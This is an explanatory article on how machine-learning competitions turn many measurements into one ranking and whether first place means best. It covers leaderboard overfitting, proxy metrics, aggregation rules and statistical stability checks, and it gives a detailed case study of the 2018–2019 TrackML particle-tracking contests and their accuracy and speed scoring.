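# Does a single leaderboard score pick the best machine-learning algorithm? Evidence from competitions

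## How a contest turns many measurements into one ranking

In a machine-learning competition, many teams write programs for the same task within a set time, and the organisers rank the programs by a score they announced beforehand. The task might be to outline tumours in scans, forecast a shop's sales or reconstruct the tracks of particles in a detector. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (Albrecht, Andreoletti and colleagues, 2025) defines a challenge as a time-limited, skill-based scientific contest that ends in a total ranking of the participants and the choice of winners. The format goes back at least to 1986, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, adopted it for work on machine translation. Kaggle, now the most widely used platform, opened in 2010.

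Contests can settle comparisons that ordinary papers leave open. If one group publishes results for algorithm A on its own data and another publishes results for algorithm B on different data, a reader cannot tell whether the better number comes from the better algorithm or the easier data. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin, 2020) gives this difficulty as a reason for holding contests in physics. A contest gives everyone the same data and scores all entries in the same way. Whether first place identifies the best algorithm depends on how the organisers combined many measurements into one ranking.

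### Training data, hidden answers and two leaderboards

The organisers first divide their data into a training set and a test set. Teams build their programs on the training set, which contains both the inputs and the correct answers, while the organisers keep back the answers to the test set. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a typical contest, in which hundreds of participants compete for prize money and a submission is a list of predicted answers, one for each test case. The server compares the list with the hidden answers and returns a score, and the team revises its program and tries again.

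In some contests, entrants submit the program itself. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Kaggle staff, describes contests in which the platform runs each program on an isolated server without network access, so that the test data stays on the platform's servers. Organisers who want to limit or measure running time and memory also need this arrangement, because a list of answers does not show how long it took to produce.

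A team learns a little about the hidden answers from every score it receives. To limit the effect on the final ranking, Kaggle splits the test set in two. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues describe the procedure in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Kaggle shuffles the two parts together and releases all the inputs without answers, so that teams should not know which cases belong to which part. The server scores each submission on both parts, but during the contest it shows only the score on one, which determines the public leaderboard. The score on the other part, which gave entrants no feedback, determines the private leaderboard, the final ranking that decides the winners. Bönisch and Losaria (2025) point out in *Kaggle Chronicles* that a team can lead the public leaderboard for a month and finish last on the private one.

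The protection lasts only while the private scores stay private. ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning contest, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). Those scores gave teams plenty of feedback on the test set, even though the tasks were private.

### Why organisers want one number

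Organisers have to rank the entries to award a prize, and with hundreds of teams they need a rule that everyone can read before starting and that a computer can apply without argument. But the people who will use the winning program care about many things. Pavão's *How to judge a competition* lists accuracy, fairness, whether the program's stated confidence is realistic, whether anyone can understand its decisions, and how much time, memory, energy and data it uses. Organisers have several ways of turning such a list into a single ranking.

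Organisers can score a proxy metric, which stands in for the quantity people care about when that quantity is too costly or too vague to score. For example, a hospital wants patients to live longer, but the contest score may measure how well a program's outline of a tumour overlaps with a radiologist's. Choosing a good proxy requires knowledge of both the field and machine learning, and Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin warn that organisers have to understand the potential flaws of both.

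Organizers can also compute a composite score, one number made from several measurements. Suppose a contest takes the percentage of correct answers and subtracts two points for every second of running time. An entry with 90% in one second gets 88, and an entry with 94% in four seconds gets 86, so the faster entry wins. The trade-off rate, meaning the accuracy needed to make up for each extra second, is two points per second. At one point per second, the scores are 89 and 90, and the more accurate entry wins.

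Finally, organisers need an aggregation rule, which turns results on many cases, tasks or metrics into one ranking. The contest platform Codabench lets them choose sum, average, minimum, maximum or average rank, according to its *Leaderboard Functionality* page. The *CrossMoDA 2021 challenge*, a contest on brain scans, used a more elaborate rule. Its organisers ranked the teams separately for each patient, each anatomical region and each of two measures, averaged those ranks within each patient, and then averaged again across patients.

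The choice matters even with only three candidates and four measures, as a table from Pavão illustrates. The last three columns below are calculated from his numbers. Higher scores are better, and rank 1 is best.

| | Measure 1 | Measure 2 | Measure 3 | Measure 4 | Mean | Median | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.55 | 2 |
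| Candidate 3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.60 | 2 |

Candidate 1 wins by the mean, candidates 1 and 3 tie for first by the median, and all three tie by average rank. Head-to-head comparison produces no overall winner, because candidate 1 beats candidate 2 on two of the three measures that separate them, candidate 2 beats candidate 3 on two, and candidate 3 beats candidate 1 on two. Voting theorists call this cycle the Condorcet paradox. Pavão still suggests average rank as a sensible default because it has performed well in experiments on machine-learning benchmarks, but this doesn't prove that its winner is the right one.

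### Five ways first place can fail to mean best

- Chance can pick the winner when the test set is small. If 100 equally good entries each have an 80% chance of getting any case right, independently of one another, the odds are about two in three that at least one of them gets a perfect score on 20 cases.
- Leaderboard overfitting is a gain in the visible score that comes from repeated feedback and does not carry over to new data. A team that submits 50 lists of coin flips for 100 yes-or-no cases can expect the luckiest list to get about 61 right on the public leaderboard, and coin flips will get about 50 right on the next hundred.
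- A proxy can miss the goal, so that an entry does well on what the organisers measure and badly on what they want. If a contest for spam filters counts only the spam that each filter blocks, a filter that blocks all mail wins.
- Arbitrary weights or an arbitrary aggregation rule can decide the order, when another choice would have been just as reasonable. Entry A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on three cases and entry B scores 0.8 on each; B has the higher mean, and A wins two cases out of three.
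- An average can hide a weak condition. A translation program gets 96% of all sentences right and every medical sentence wrong, because medical sentences make up only 3% of the test.

A leaderboard that reports scores to four decimals makes it easy to overlook chance. In Kaggle's Global Wheat Detection contest, the top three shared $15,000, and Pavão notes that third place beat fourth by only 0.0001, yet contest rules often state that chance plays no part. For classification tasks, he cites a rule of thumb that Isabelle Guyon and colleagues suggested in 1998: the number of test cases should be 100 divided by the best entry's error rate. If the best entry errs on 1% of cases, the test set needs 10,000. When he redrew the test data of one past contest, the rankings were unstable with fewer than 1,000 cases and nearly stable by 10,000 on most of the contest's datasets.

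More test data reduces the role of chance, and a properly private leaderboard removes most of the reward for overfitting. Neither fixes a bad proxy, an arbitrary weight or a concealed weakness, even if the test set is infinitely large.

### Two entries with the same average

Suppose a contest ranks programs that detect pedestrians from a car. The test set has 1,000 images, 950 taken in daylight and 50 after dark, and each program's score is the share of images it gets right.

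| | Daylight (950 images) | Dark (50 images) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry A | 905 right (95.3%) | 45 right (90%) | 95.0% |
| Entry B | 940 right (98.9%) | 10 right (20%) | 95.0% |

The leaderboard shows a tie between a detector that works at night and one that mostly does not. On Codabench, the one submitted first would rank higher if no other column separated them.

The two middle columns give a per-condition breakdown, which reports performance separately for each kind of input or situation instead of as one average. The organisers could use it to give both conditions equal weight, and entry A would then win by 92.6% to 59.5%. Pavão recommends the same calculation, called balanced accuracy, for tests in which one class of answer is much rarer than the others. Equal weighting is also a choice, however, and it doesn't suit every user. A delivery company that drives only in daylight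 would do better with entry B, which makes 10 mistakes in daylight compared with entry A's 45. The two overall scores match only because darkness happens to make up 5% of this test set. For a taxi firm that does 20% of its driving after dark, entry A would get 94.2% right and entry B 83.2%.

Which entry is the better detector therefore depends on the use, and anyone who says that a contest found the best algorithm has to say for whom it is best. Sometimes a single score is enough, as in the 2018 TrackML particle-tracking contest, where the accuracy score sufficed when physicists checked it against their own measures. Breaking results down by condition leaves fewer cases in each group, so with five dark images instead of fifty, chance would again affect the ranking.

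### Three tools for checking a ranking

A post-hoc check is an analysis done after the contest, using measures or data that did not decide the ranking. Many of these checks examine rank stability, which is how often the order of entries stays the same when the test cases, metric or weights change. They rely mainly on three statistical tools.

The bootstrap simulates a new test set by resampling the old one. From a test set of *n* cases, an analyst draws *n* cases at random, putting each back before drawing the next, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then runs the whole ranking procedure on the new set, and repeats both steps perhaps 1,000 times, the example number given in *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues, 2021).

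Suppose entry A beats entry B by 6 points on one case and loses by 1 point on each of four others, so A leads by 2 points in total. That lead depends on the one case A won. If five cases are redrawn with replacement, A stays ahead whenever that case appears at least once. The chance that it doesn't appear is (4/5)⁵, or 33%, so A keeps the lead in only 67% of redraws. Having fewer cases can make ranks less stable. In a contest between search-ranking programs, *MS MARCO* (2021) reports that the public leader's rank varied more over redraws of the 45 private queries than over redraws of the 5,793 public ones.

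The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares two entries case by case. Suppose A's score minus B's is +5, +3, +4, +2, −1 and +6 on six cases. The analyst ranks the differences by size from 1 to 6, ignoring the signs, then adds up the ranks on each side, which gives 20 for A and 1 for B. If the entries were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, so all 2⁶ = 64 patterns of signs would be equally likely. Only two patterns favour A at least this strongly (no minus at all, or a minus on the smallest difference alone), so the probability of such a result by chance is 2/64, about 3%. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test, despite its similar name, compares two sets of scores without pairing them.

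On the five cases from the bootstrap example, the signed-rank test leans toward B, although A has the higher mean. A's four small losses are tied, so each gets the average of ranks 1 to 4, which is 2.5. That gives B a total of 10, against 5 for A's one large win. The mean is the better guide for a user who wants the highest total, but one who wants the program that does better on most cases should give the test more weight.

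Ten entries make 45 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold, 45 comparisons between equally good entries would produce about two false positives. Analysts therefore correct for the number of tests. Holm's method, which *KPIs 2024 Challenge* (2025) applied to a contest on kidney tissue images, compares the smallest of the 45 p-values with 5% divided by 45, the next smallest with 5% divided by 44, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. Wiesenfarth and colleagues caution that a difference that misses the threshold does not show that two entries are equal, because there may have been too few test cases to detect a difference.

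Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings of the same entries. It is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. If one ranking is A, B, C, D and the other is B, A, C, D, they agree on five of the six pairs, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

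Analysts often combine tau with the bootstrap by comparing the official ranking with the ranking from each redraw. For one task of the kidney contest, the average tau was 0.93, so most of the ranking was probably stable. But tau gives every pair of algorithms equal weight. In a ranking of four, swapping the first two or the last two gives the same tau of 0.67, though only the first swap changes the winner. A reader who cares about first place therefore also needs to know the share of redraws in which the winner stays first.

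## TrackML 2018: a single accuracy score checked against physicists' own measures

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the accelerator at CERN near Geneva, collides protons, and layers of silicon sensors around the collision point record points where the resulting charged particles pass. Physicists must then work out which points came from the same particle. This step is called tracking, and the rest of the analysis depends on it. Existing programs do it accurately but slowly. *The TrackML particle tracking challenge* (Emeliyanov, 2019) put tracking's share of the overall computing budget at up to 70%. An upgrade of the accelerator will put about 200 proton collisions in each recording, and the running time of existing programs grows faster than the number of points.

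In 2018 a team of physicists and computer scientists turned the problem into a contest, TrackML, hoping that outsiders would find new methods. The Accuracy phase, which did not score running time, ran on Kaggle from May to August and drew 656 participants. A later contest added speed to the score. Afterwards the organisers examined the leading entries with measures physicists use in their own work. Amrouche, Basara and colleagues (2019), in *The Tracking Machine Learning challenge*, concluded that the single score had been "accurate and effective in selecting the best algorithms". The evidence for this conclusion is strong in some respects and weak in others.

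### Joining 100,000 points into 10,000 tracks

Each recording, or event, contains about 100,000 points, which physicists call hits, from about 10,000 particles. Each particle leaves between 4 and 20 hits, with an average of 12. Entrants received the position of every hit and had to give each one a track number, so that hits with the same number formed one track. There are too many possible groupings to try them all. Rousseau (2018), in *TrackML, the Tracking Machine Learning challenge*, put the number at roughly a 1 followed by 500,000 zeros.

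A magnetic field bends the paths of charged particles, slow ones more than fast ones, so the hits of one particle lie along an arc of a helix. They are too spread out for a person to join by eye. An uneven field and collisions with the detector material distort the arc. Some sensors miss a particle, and noise adds hits that belong to no particle. The data were simulated, so the organisers knew which particle had made each hit. They gave entrants about 10,000 events with the answers for training.

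In a real experiment, physicists then use each track to estimate how fast the particle was moving and where it started. The organisers left this step out of the contest because they considered its methods well established and expected good groupings of hits to lead to good estimates.

### From eighty figures to one number

Physicists do not normally judge a tracking program by a single number. Rousseau counted 58 figures in the performance chapter of one design report for CMS, a large LHC experiment, and 80 in the equivalent chapter for its counterpart ATLAS. *The TrackML high-energy physics tracking challenge on Kaggle* lists the main things physicists look for: high efficiency (the share of real particles that the program finds), a low fake rate (the share of its tracks that match no real particle), and precise estimates of each particle's momentum and origin.

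The organisers scored each entry by the weighted fraction of hits it assigned correctly. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin call this choice "somewhat counter-intuitive", because physicists usually count tracks. The organisers had tried the score in 2017 on a two-dimensional version of the problem with 20 tracks per event, and they judged that it had picked out the best algorithms.

The calculation has five steps:

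1. Ignore any track with fewer than four hits, and any particle that left fewer than four.
2. For each remaining track, find its majority particle, the one that shares the most hits with it.
3. Divide the number of shared hits by the number of hits in the track, which gives the track purity. Then divide it by the number of hits the particle left, which gives the particle purity.
4. If both purities are above 50%, count the track as good and add up the weights of its shared hits. Any other track earns nothing.
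5. Add up the good tracks in each event, and average over events.

As a formula, with *N* events and a weight *w* for each hit:

*S* = (1/*N*) × Σ (events) Σ (good tracks) Σ (shared hits) *w*

The weights in one event sum to 1, so a perfect answer scores 1. The two 50% rules prevent double counting, because two tracks cannot each contain more than half of one particle's hits, and two particles cannot each supply more than half of one track.

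Each weight is the product of two factors, one for the particle's momentum and one for the hit's position along the track. The momentum factor rises from 0.2 at 0.5 GeV (a unit particle physicists use for momentum) to 1.0 at 3 GeV (Salzburger, 2019, *Tracking Machine Learning Challenge Summary from Phase 1 & Phase 2*). High-momentum particles are rarer and more likely to come from a process worth studying. The position factor is highest for the innermost hits, which help locate where the particle started, and the outermost hits, which provide more of the curve used to measure its momentum. Noise hits have zero weight.

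### One good track and one split particle

Suppose an event contains only two particles, P with 9 hits and Q with 11, and all 20 hits have the same weight. An entry reports three tracks and leaves one of P's hits unassigned.

| Track | Hits from P | Hits from Q | Track purity | Particle purity | Hits that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 8/9 = 89% | 8/9 = 89% | 8 (good) |
| B | 0 | 5 | 5/5 = 100% | 5/11 = 45% | 0 (split) |
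| C | 0 | 5 | 5/5 = 100% | 5/11 = 45% | 0 (split) |

The score is 8/20, or 0.40. Tracks B and C contain no wrong hits, but each has less than half of Q's hits, so neither adds to the score.

The formula has no separate penalty for the stray Q hit in track A. Kiehn and colleagues argue that it does not need one, because a hit in the wrong track is also missing from the right one. The effect is large here, since putting that hit in track B would have given B 6 of Q's 11 hits, or 55%, and raised the score to 14/20, or 0.70.

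The momentum weights can change the result just as much. If P is fast and each of its hits weighs 1.0, while Q is slow and each of its hits weighs 0.2, the original answer scores 8/11.2, or 0.71. If the weights are swapped, the same answer scores 1.6/12.8, or 0.13. The organisers' view of which particles matter therefore directly affected the ranking, so it was especially useful that they later looked at the results without the weights.

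### Would other test events have changed the order?

The test set had 125 events. Kaggle used 36 of them for the public leaderboard and the other 89 for the private one, and ranks 1 to 19 were identical on both. Rousseau's slides give the scores of several leading entries:

| Place | Entrant | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top Quarks | Track following | 92.2% |
| 2 | outrunner | Neural network that compares pairs of hits | 90.3% |
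| 3 | Sergey Gorbunov | Track following | 89.4% |
| 4 | Dmitry Emeliyanov | Track following | 87.1% |
| 7 | Yuval & Trian | Clustering | 80.4% |
| 9 | CPMP | Clustering | 80.1% |
| 12 | Finnies | Recurrent neural network | 74.8% |

Track following, which the LHC experiments already use, starts from two or three hits and extends the track outwards layer by layer. Clustering transforms hit positions so that hits on the same helix end up close together. The organisers gave everyone a simple clustering program that scored about 20%. According to Emeliyanov, only nine teams scored above 80%.

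Amrouche and colleagues also compared pairs of entries with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the 36 public events. Among the leaders, only four pairs had a p-value above one in a million. Two of these, 10th against 11th (3 in a million) and 7th against 9th (3 in 100,000), were still far below any usual threshold. The difference was less clear for the other two, 8th against 7th (0.03) and 8th against 9th (0.08).

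The test set has only 36 events, but they contain around 360,000 tracks. Each event's score is an average over thousands of particles, so it varies little by chance, and a better program can win consistently across events. If one entry beats another on all 36, the two-sided p-value is 2 in 2³⁶, or about 3 in 100 billion.

The organisers slightly overstated the evidence when they wrote that chance could not have changed the final ranking, because a p-value of 0.08 misses the usual 5% threshold. The p-value of 0.03 would also miss the 2.5% limit that Holm's correction sets here. Eighth place is therefore uncertain on this evidence, although the 89 private events, which the test did not use, gave the same order. No prize depended on eighth place, because the cash went to the top three and TrackML's *Final Results* lists separate awards from an advisory committee to 7th, 9th and 12th place for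 their methods.

Comparing the two leaderboards also cannot reveal faults that both share. The organisers later found several in the simulation, and *The Tracking Machine Learning challenge* (Amrouche, Basara and colleagues, 2021), their report on the follow-up contest, describes them. Electrons scattered too strongly, which affected at most 0.5% of particles. The simulation used the wrong thickness for some sensors when calculating how many cells a particle would set off. It also spread the collisions over 5.5 millimetres along the beam, when 55 would have been closer to what physicists expect after the upgrade. The organisers checked that these faults had not affected the outcome, but testing on more events from the same simulation would never have revealed them.

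The contest also ended while the programs were still improving. The leading score passed 90% only in the last days, and Kiehn and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau, so they thought a longer contest might have produced better results. The statistical tests show that Top Quarks submitted the most accurate answers by the deadline, but not that its approach would have stayed ahead of outrunner's with another three months of work.

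### What the efficiency curves showed

For the physics check, the organisers downloaded the top submissions and compared them with the ground truth, particle by particle. They calculated efficiency only for primary particles with more than four hits. Most primary particles start close to the collision point. The organisers excluded secondary particles, which primary particles produce later by decaying or hitting the detector. They plotted efficiency against the particles' momentum, direction around the beam, direction relative to the beam, and starting distance from the centre.

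A good program should produce high, flat curves. The detector is symmetrical around the beam, for instance, so efficiency should not vary with the angle around it, and a dip suggests a fault in the program. Rousseau's slides show a submission that performed poorly where the angle wraps from +π to −π, which are the same direction. Such a fault would barely change an average over all particles.

The plots covered the top 13 entries, those ranked 20th, 50th and 100th, and the organisers' simple program. With one exception, better-ranked entries had higher and flatter curves. The best entries found 99% of particles over a wide range of conditions. That is higher than the winner's score of 92%, partly because a particle counts as found in the efficiency measure once a good track contains just over half of its hits, and partly because secondary particles are harder to find.

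An entrant could have concentrated on the most common and heavily weighted particles and neglected the rest, but the per-condition breakdown suggests that the leaders did not. As Rousseau put it, participants who optimised a single score had also optimised the physicists' own criteria.

"Best" here means best among the entrants. The organisers had no direct comparison with the programs that the LHC experiments use, which would have needed adapting to the simulated detector. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin note that those programs usually ignore particles below about 0.4 GeV, whereas the contest went down to 0.15 GeV. *A Common Tracking Software Project* (2021) later ran a standard tracking method on the TrackML detector, but without tuning it for that detector, and it measured efficiency only for particles above 1 GeV with at least nine measurements. Its results do not settle how the contest entries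 compare with a well-tuned standard program.

### The specialist in 100th place

The exception was the entry ranked 100th, by Diogo Ferreira of the University of Lisbon. It had the highest efficiency of the plotted entries for particles that started far from the beam.

Ferreira's program looks up patterns. From the training data, it stores every sequence of sensor modules that a particle crossed, which he calls a route, along with the average position of the hits on each module. Given a new event, it assigns hits to the closest matching route. Near the beam, many particles follow almost the same route, so the program confuses them. Far from the beam there are few particles, and a route usually identifies just one.

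This added little to his score. Few particles start far out, and many of those that do are secondary particles, which tend to be slow and so have low weights. If the particles that start far out made up 1% of the total weight, finding all of them rather than none would add one percentage point to a program's score, about half the gap between first and second place. That percentage point could matter more than all the others to a physicist searching for particles that travel some distance before they decay.

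Ferreira's program would be a poor replacement for the winning one, because it does badly where most of the particles are, and Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin call it impractical wherever similar tracks crowd together. But it could be a useful supplement, and a reader of the leaderboard would have had no reason to look at it. The organisers write that they found it "somewhat accidentally" during the analysis after the contest, and they named it the organisers' pick.

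### Where the winner was weak

Particles often fly out in narrow bundles, and some of the phenomena that physicists most want to detect produce such bundles. A program can easily mix up the hits of two particles that are close together, so the organisers also plotted efficiency against the angular distance to the nearest other particle. They calculated this distance as ΔR = √(Δφ² + Δη²), where Δφ is the difference in direction around the beam and Δη is the difference in a measure of the angle to the beam.

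Top Quarks, like the other entries, was less efficient for particles with close neighbours. The loss was limited, and Amrouche and colleagues point out that the programs now in use at the LHC have the same problem. Entrants had no special reason to work on crowded regions, because a particle's weight in the score depended on its momentum, regardless of what else was nearby.

Very fast particles leave almost straight tracks, which ought to be easy to find, yet efficiency was slightly lower for particles above 8 GeV. Amrouche and colleagues discuss this dip mainly in their 2021 report, because it was more pronounced in the contest that included speed, but they note that it was already visible in 2018. They think the later dip probably arose because entrants took shortcuts to save time and didn't notice the lost efficiency, since these particles contributed so little to the score. Although the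 weights favour fast particles, fewer than one particle in a thousand is that fast. Even if each one counted five times as much as every other particle, together they would make up no more than 0.5% of the score, so a program that missed a tenth of them would lose at most 0.05 percentage points.

### How independent was the check?

Amrouche and colleagues counted a particle as correctly reconstructed if its track had contributed to the score. Efficiency and score therefore used the same test of success, which required both purities to be above 50%. This made the check partly circular, because an entry with a high score was very likely to have high efficiency.

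The check was not entirely circular, because the accuracy score and efficiency can disagree. Suppose one entry finds all ten particles but only 60% of each one's hits, while another finds seven particles with all their hits and misses the other three. With equal weights, the first entry has the lower score (0.60 against 0.70) but the higher efficiency (100% against 70%). In the later contest, two entries with almost equal accuracy scores had different efficiencies. The check also removed the weights and broke the results down by condition, and neither the unweighted results nor the breakdown can be worked out from the score.

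It could not test the 50% rule itself. Other physicists use different thresholds. *Using Line Segment Tracking to enable ML-based Track Reconstruction in CMS* (2026), for example, accepts a track only if more than 75% of its building blocks, small groups of hits, come from one particle. The TrackML organisers had the submissions and the correct answers, so they could have rescored the entries with a stricter threshold and seen whether the ranking changed. With a 75% threshold, an entry whose tracks typically contained 40% wrong hits would have lost nearly all of its score.

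False tracks are a bigger gap in the score. Kiehn and colleagues' argument that a misplaced hit loses points elsewhere holds only for hits that could have earned points. Noise hits have no weight, and neither do hits from particles that left three or fewer, so a false track made from them doesn't lower the score. Neither does one made from hits the program could not otherwise place. Entrants therefore had good reason to guess. In the later contest, Gorbunov's program accepted almost everything it found in its final passes, including many wrong combinations.

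Amrouche and colleagues sorted each entry's tracks into four kinds: good, split, "multiple" (typically merging two particles) and "bad" (with both purities below 50%). The 20th-ranked entry stood out for its high proportion of good tracks among those it reported. A physicist who minds false tracks more than missed particles might prefer it to several higher-ranked entries, but the organisers did not rank entries by fake rate.

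Later researchers have included false tracks directly in the score. *Curvature-Aware Edge Dynamic GNNs for Low-$p_T$ Track Reconstruction at HL-LHC* (2026) multiplies efficiency by one minus the fake rate. Two programs that both find 95% of particles, with fake rates of 2% and 20%, would score 0.93 and 0.76. *mkFit for track fitting with the CMS Phase-2 detector* (2026) compared two methods for the final fitting step and found similar efficiency but different fake rates. The newer method had up to 1.5 times the fake rate of the other at low momentum, but almost half the fake rate above 10 GeV.

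The organisers had not yet reported how well the entries' tracks could be used to estimate a particle's momentum and origin. Amrouche and colleagues described that study as still in progress. The extra weight that the score gave to the innermost and outermost hits was meant as a proxy for the precision of these estimates. The proxy is sensible, but without the estimates nobody could tell whether the weights were the right size.

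The plots included only 16 of the 656 participants. Only three of the 16 ranked below 13th, and two of those were unusual, the 20th for its clean tracks and the 100th for its results on distant particles. Three entries are too few to estimate how many other low-ranked entries had such strengths. There may not be many, since large groups of entrants built on the same public code and had similar scores. The check gives good reason to trust the order of the leaders on typical particles, but very little reason to assume that none of the other 640 entries did better on unusual ones.

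### Second place took a day per event

Pei-Lien Chou, a software engineer in Taiwan who competed as "outrunner", came second with what was probably the most original of the leading entries. The program uses a neural network to estimate the probability that any two hits belong to the same track. With 100,000 hits, these probabilities form a 100,000 by 100,000 table, and the program uses it to build tracks by picking the most likely partners one at a time.

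Salzburger says that Chou's program took about a day per event, and Emeliyanov says that some events took up to three days. The winner needed 8 minutes, according to Kiehn (2019), in *Other solutions submitted to the TrackML challenge*, and Gorbunov's third-placed program needed 1.2 minutes on a single processor core. Gorbunov's program scored 0.9 percentage points less than Chou's but ran roughly 1,200 times faster.

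Physicists expect to process between 10 and 100 billion events a year after the LHC upgrade. At a day per event, even 10 billion would need 27 million computers running all year, compared with about 23,000 processor cores at Gorbunov's speed. The methods in use when the organisers designed the contest took around 10 seconds per event. For use at the LHC, the third-placed program was a better choice than the second-placed one.

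The organisers deliberately left running time out of the score. Inventing an algorithm and writing fast software call for different skills, so they decided early on to hold one contest for accuracy and another that also counted speed.

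## TrackML 2018 to 2019: accuracy and speed in one formula

The second TrackML contest, the Throughput phase, opened on 3 September 2018, a few weeks after the first closed. The task was the same, but this time teams uploaded their programs to Codalab, which ran and timed them. The organisers hoped for accurate programs that took about 10 seconds per event. To rank the entries, they had to decide how much extra speed would make up for a given loss of accuracy.

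Their composite score was:

score = (*S* − 0.5) × √ln(1 + 600/*t*)

Here *S* is the accuracy score from the first contest, with one change, and *t* is the average time per event in seconds. An entry scored above zero only if its accuracy was more than 50% and it took less than 600 seconds per event. The combined score had no upper limit.

In the second contest, secondary particles no longer counted towards *S*. Amrouche and colleagues (2021) explain that these particles matter less to physicists and that leaving them out made the task somewhat easier, so accuracy figures from the two contests are not directly comparable. Sergey Gorbunov, who came third in 2018 with 89.4%, reached 94.4% in the second contest, but some of that gain came from the easier scoring.

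### What each part of the formula does

The 600-second limit kept slow programs from tying up the organisers' two machines. The 50% limit kept out programs that were extremely fast but too inaccurate to be useful.

Subtracting 0.5 also affected entries above the limit, roughly doubling the proportional gain the leaders got from extra accuracy. At 94.4% accuracy, one more percentage point raises *S* − 0.5 from 0.444 to 0.454, an increase of 2.3%. Multiplying by *S* alone would have made the increase 1.1%.

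The logarithm and the square root both reduce the reward for speed as programs get faster. The speed factor, √ln(1 + 600/*t*), is 1.40 at 100 seconds per event, 2.03 at 10 seconds, 2.53 at 1 second and 2.95 at 0.1 seconds, so a thousandfold speedup across this range roughly doubles a program's score. If the organisers had divided accuracy by time instead, a program with 70% accuracy in 0.4 seconds would have beaten one with 94.4% in 0.56 seconds.

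Before choosing the formula, the organisers asked entrants from the first contest how long their programs took. The answers ranged from 100 seconds per event to a full day, so the formula had to handle a very wide range of running times. Nobody had yet submitted a program that took less than a second.

### How the organisers measured time

Each program ran on two processor cores with 4 GB of memory. The measured time covered only the entrant's own code, not reading the data or writing out the answers. A program first had to finish one event within 600 seconds, and then it ran on 50 test events.

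Repeated timings agreed to within 2%. The organisers worried that this variation could change the ranking if many entries were close together, so they announced in advance that they would time the programs again after the deadline, with 10 runs on new data. According to Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin, the new times were very close to the old ones and the ranking stayed the same.

An error of 2% would not have mattered anyway. It changes the winner's score by less than 0.002, and the winner led by 0.06.

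The choice of two cores could have mattered more. Most LHC software at the time ran on single cores, but physicists were moving towards programs that use several, so the organisers chose two as a compromise. They acknowledged that a program using only one core would run at half the speed, which they considered a small handicap. The top two entries differed in speed by almost exactly a factor of two. Both programs used two cores, so neither had this handicap, but if the winner's had used only one and taken twice as long, the contest would have ended in a virtual tie.

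The organisers also hid the programs' log files from entrants, because a program could have copied test data into its log for use in a later submission. This made debugging harder, which the organisers later gave as one reason for the low turnout.

### The formula hardly affected the order

Only seven entries scored above zero. The speed factors below are calculated from the published times.

| Place | Entrant | Accuracy | Seconds per event | Speed factor | Score |
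|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sergey Gorbunov | 94.4% | 0.56 | 2.64 | 1.17 |
| 2 | Dmitry Emeliyanov | 94.4% | 1.11 | 2.51 | 1.11 |
| 3 | Marcel Kunze | 92.8% | 7.28 | 2.10 | 0.90 |
| 4 | cubus | 89.5% | 13.5 | 1.95 | 0.77 |
| 5 | Taka | 87.5% | 53.4 | 1.58 | 0.59 |
| 6 | Vicennial | 81.5% | 25.4 | 1.79 | 0.56 |
| 7 | Sharad | 67.4% | 38.0 | 1.68 | 0.29 |

The winner's score is 0.444 × 2.64 = 1.17, the runner-up's is 0.444 × 2.51 = 1.11, and Kunze's is 0.428 × 2.10 = 0.90.

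Each of the top four was faster than every entry below it and, to one decimal place, at least as accurate. Any formula that rewards both accuracy and speed would have put these four in the same order. Only Taka's place depended on how the formula weighted speed against accuracy, because Taka was more accurate than the two entries below but slower than both. More weight on speed could have moved Taka down to sixth or seventh.

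So readers can accept that Gorbunov had the best entry on these two measures without agreeing with the organisers' trade-off rate. The organisers were partly lucky, because they could not have known in advance that the fastest program would also be among the most accurate.

### How much accuracy was a faster program worth?

The trade-off rate still mattered during the contest, because entrants used it to decide which improvements to keep. Kunze tried using a neural network to estimate where the collisions had happened. It made his program more accurate but slowed it so much that his score fell, so he used a simple geometric estimate instead. He also found that training on more events would have made the program more accurate but slower, and again the faster version scored higher.

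Halving the winner's time from 0.56 to 0.28 seconds would have raised the speed factor by 4.8%, from 2.64 to 2.77. Achieving the same gain through accuracy alone would have required *S* − 0.5 to rise by 4.8%, from 0.444 to about 0.466, an increase of about 2.2 percentage points in accuracy.

Halving the fourth entry's time from 13.5 to 6.75 seconds would have raised its speed factor by 8.6%. That would have been worth 3.4 percentage points of accuracy, because 0.395 × 1.086 is 0.429. How much accuracy a speedup was worth therefore depended on how fast and how accurate the program already was.

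To match the winner's score without running faster, the runner-up needed an accuracy of about 96.7%, 2.3 points more than he had (*S* − 0.5 = 1.173/2.509, or 0.467). After the contest he fixed some bugs and, as Emeliyanov reported in his 2019 seminar, reached 94.8% in about 0.8 seconds. This version would have scored 1.15 and still come second.

The formula looks less reasonable at higher accuracy. A program that assigned every hit correctly in 10 seconds, the organisers' target time, would score 0.5 × 2.03 = 1.01 and finish behind both Gorbunov and Emeliyanov. To beat Gorbunov, it would have had to run in less than about 2.5 seconds. Some physicists would surely still prefer the 10-second program and buy more computers to run it.

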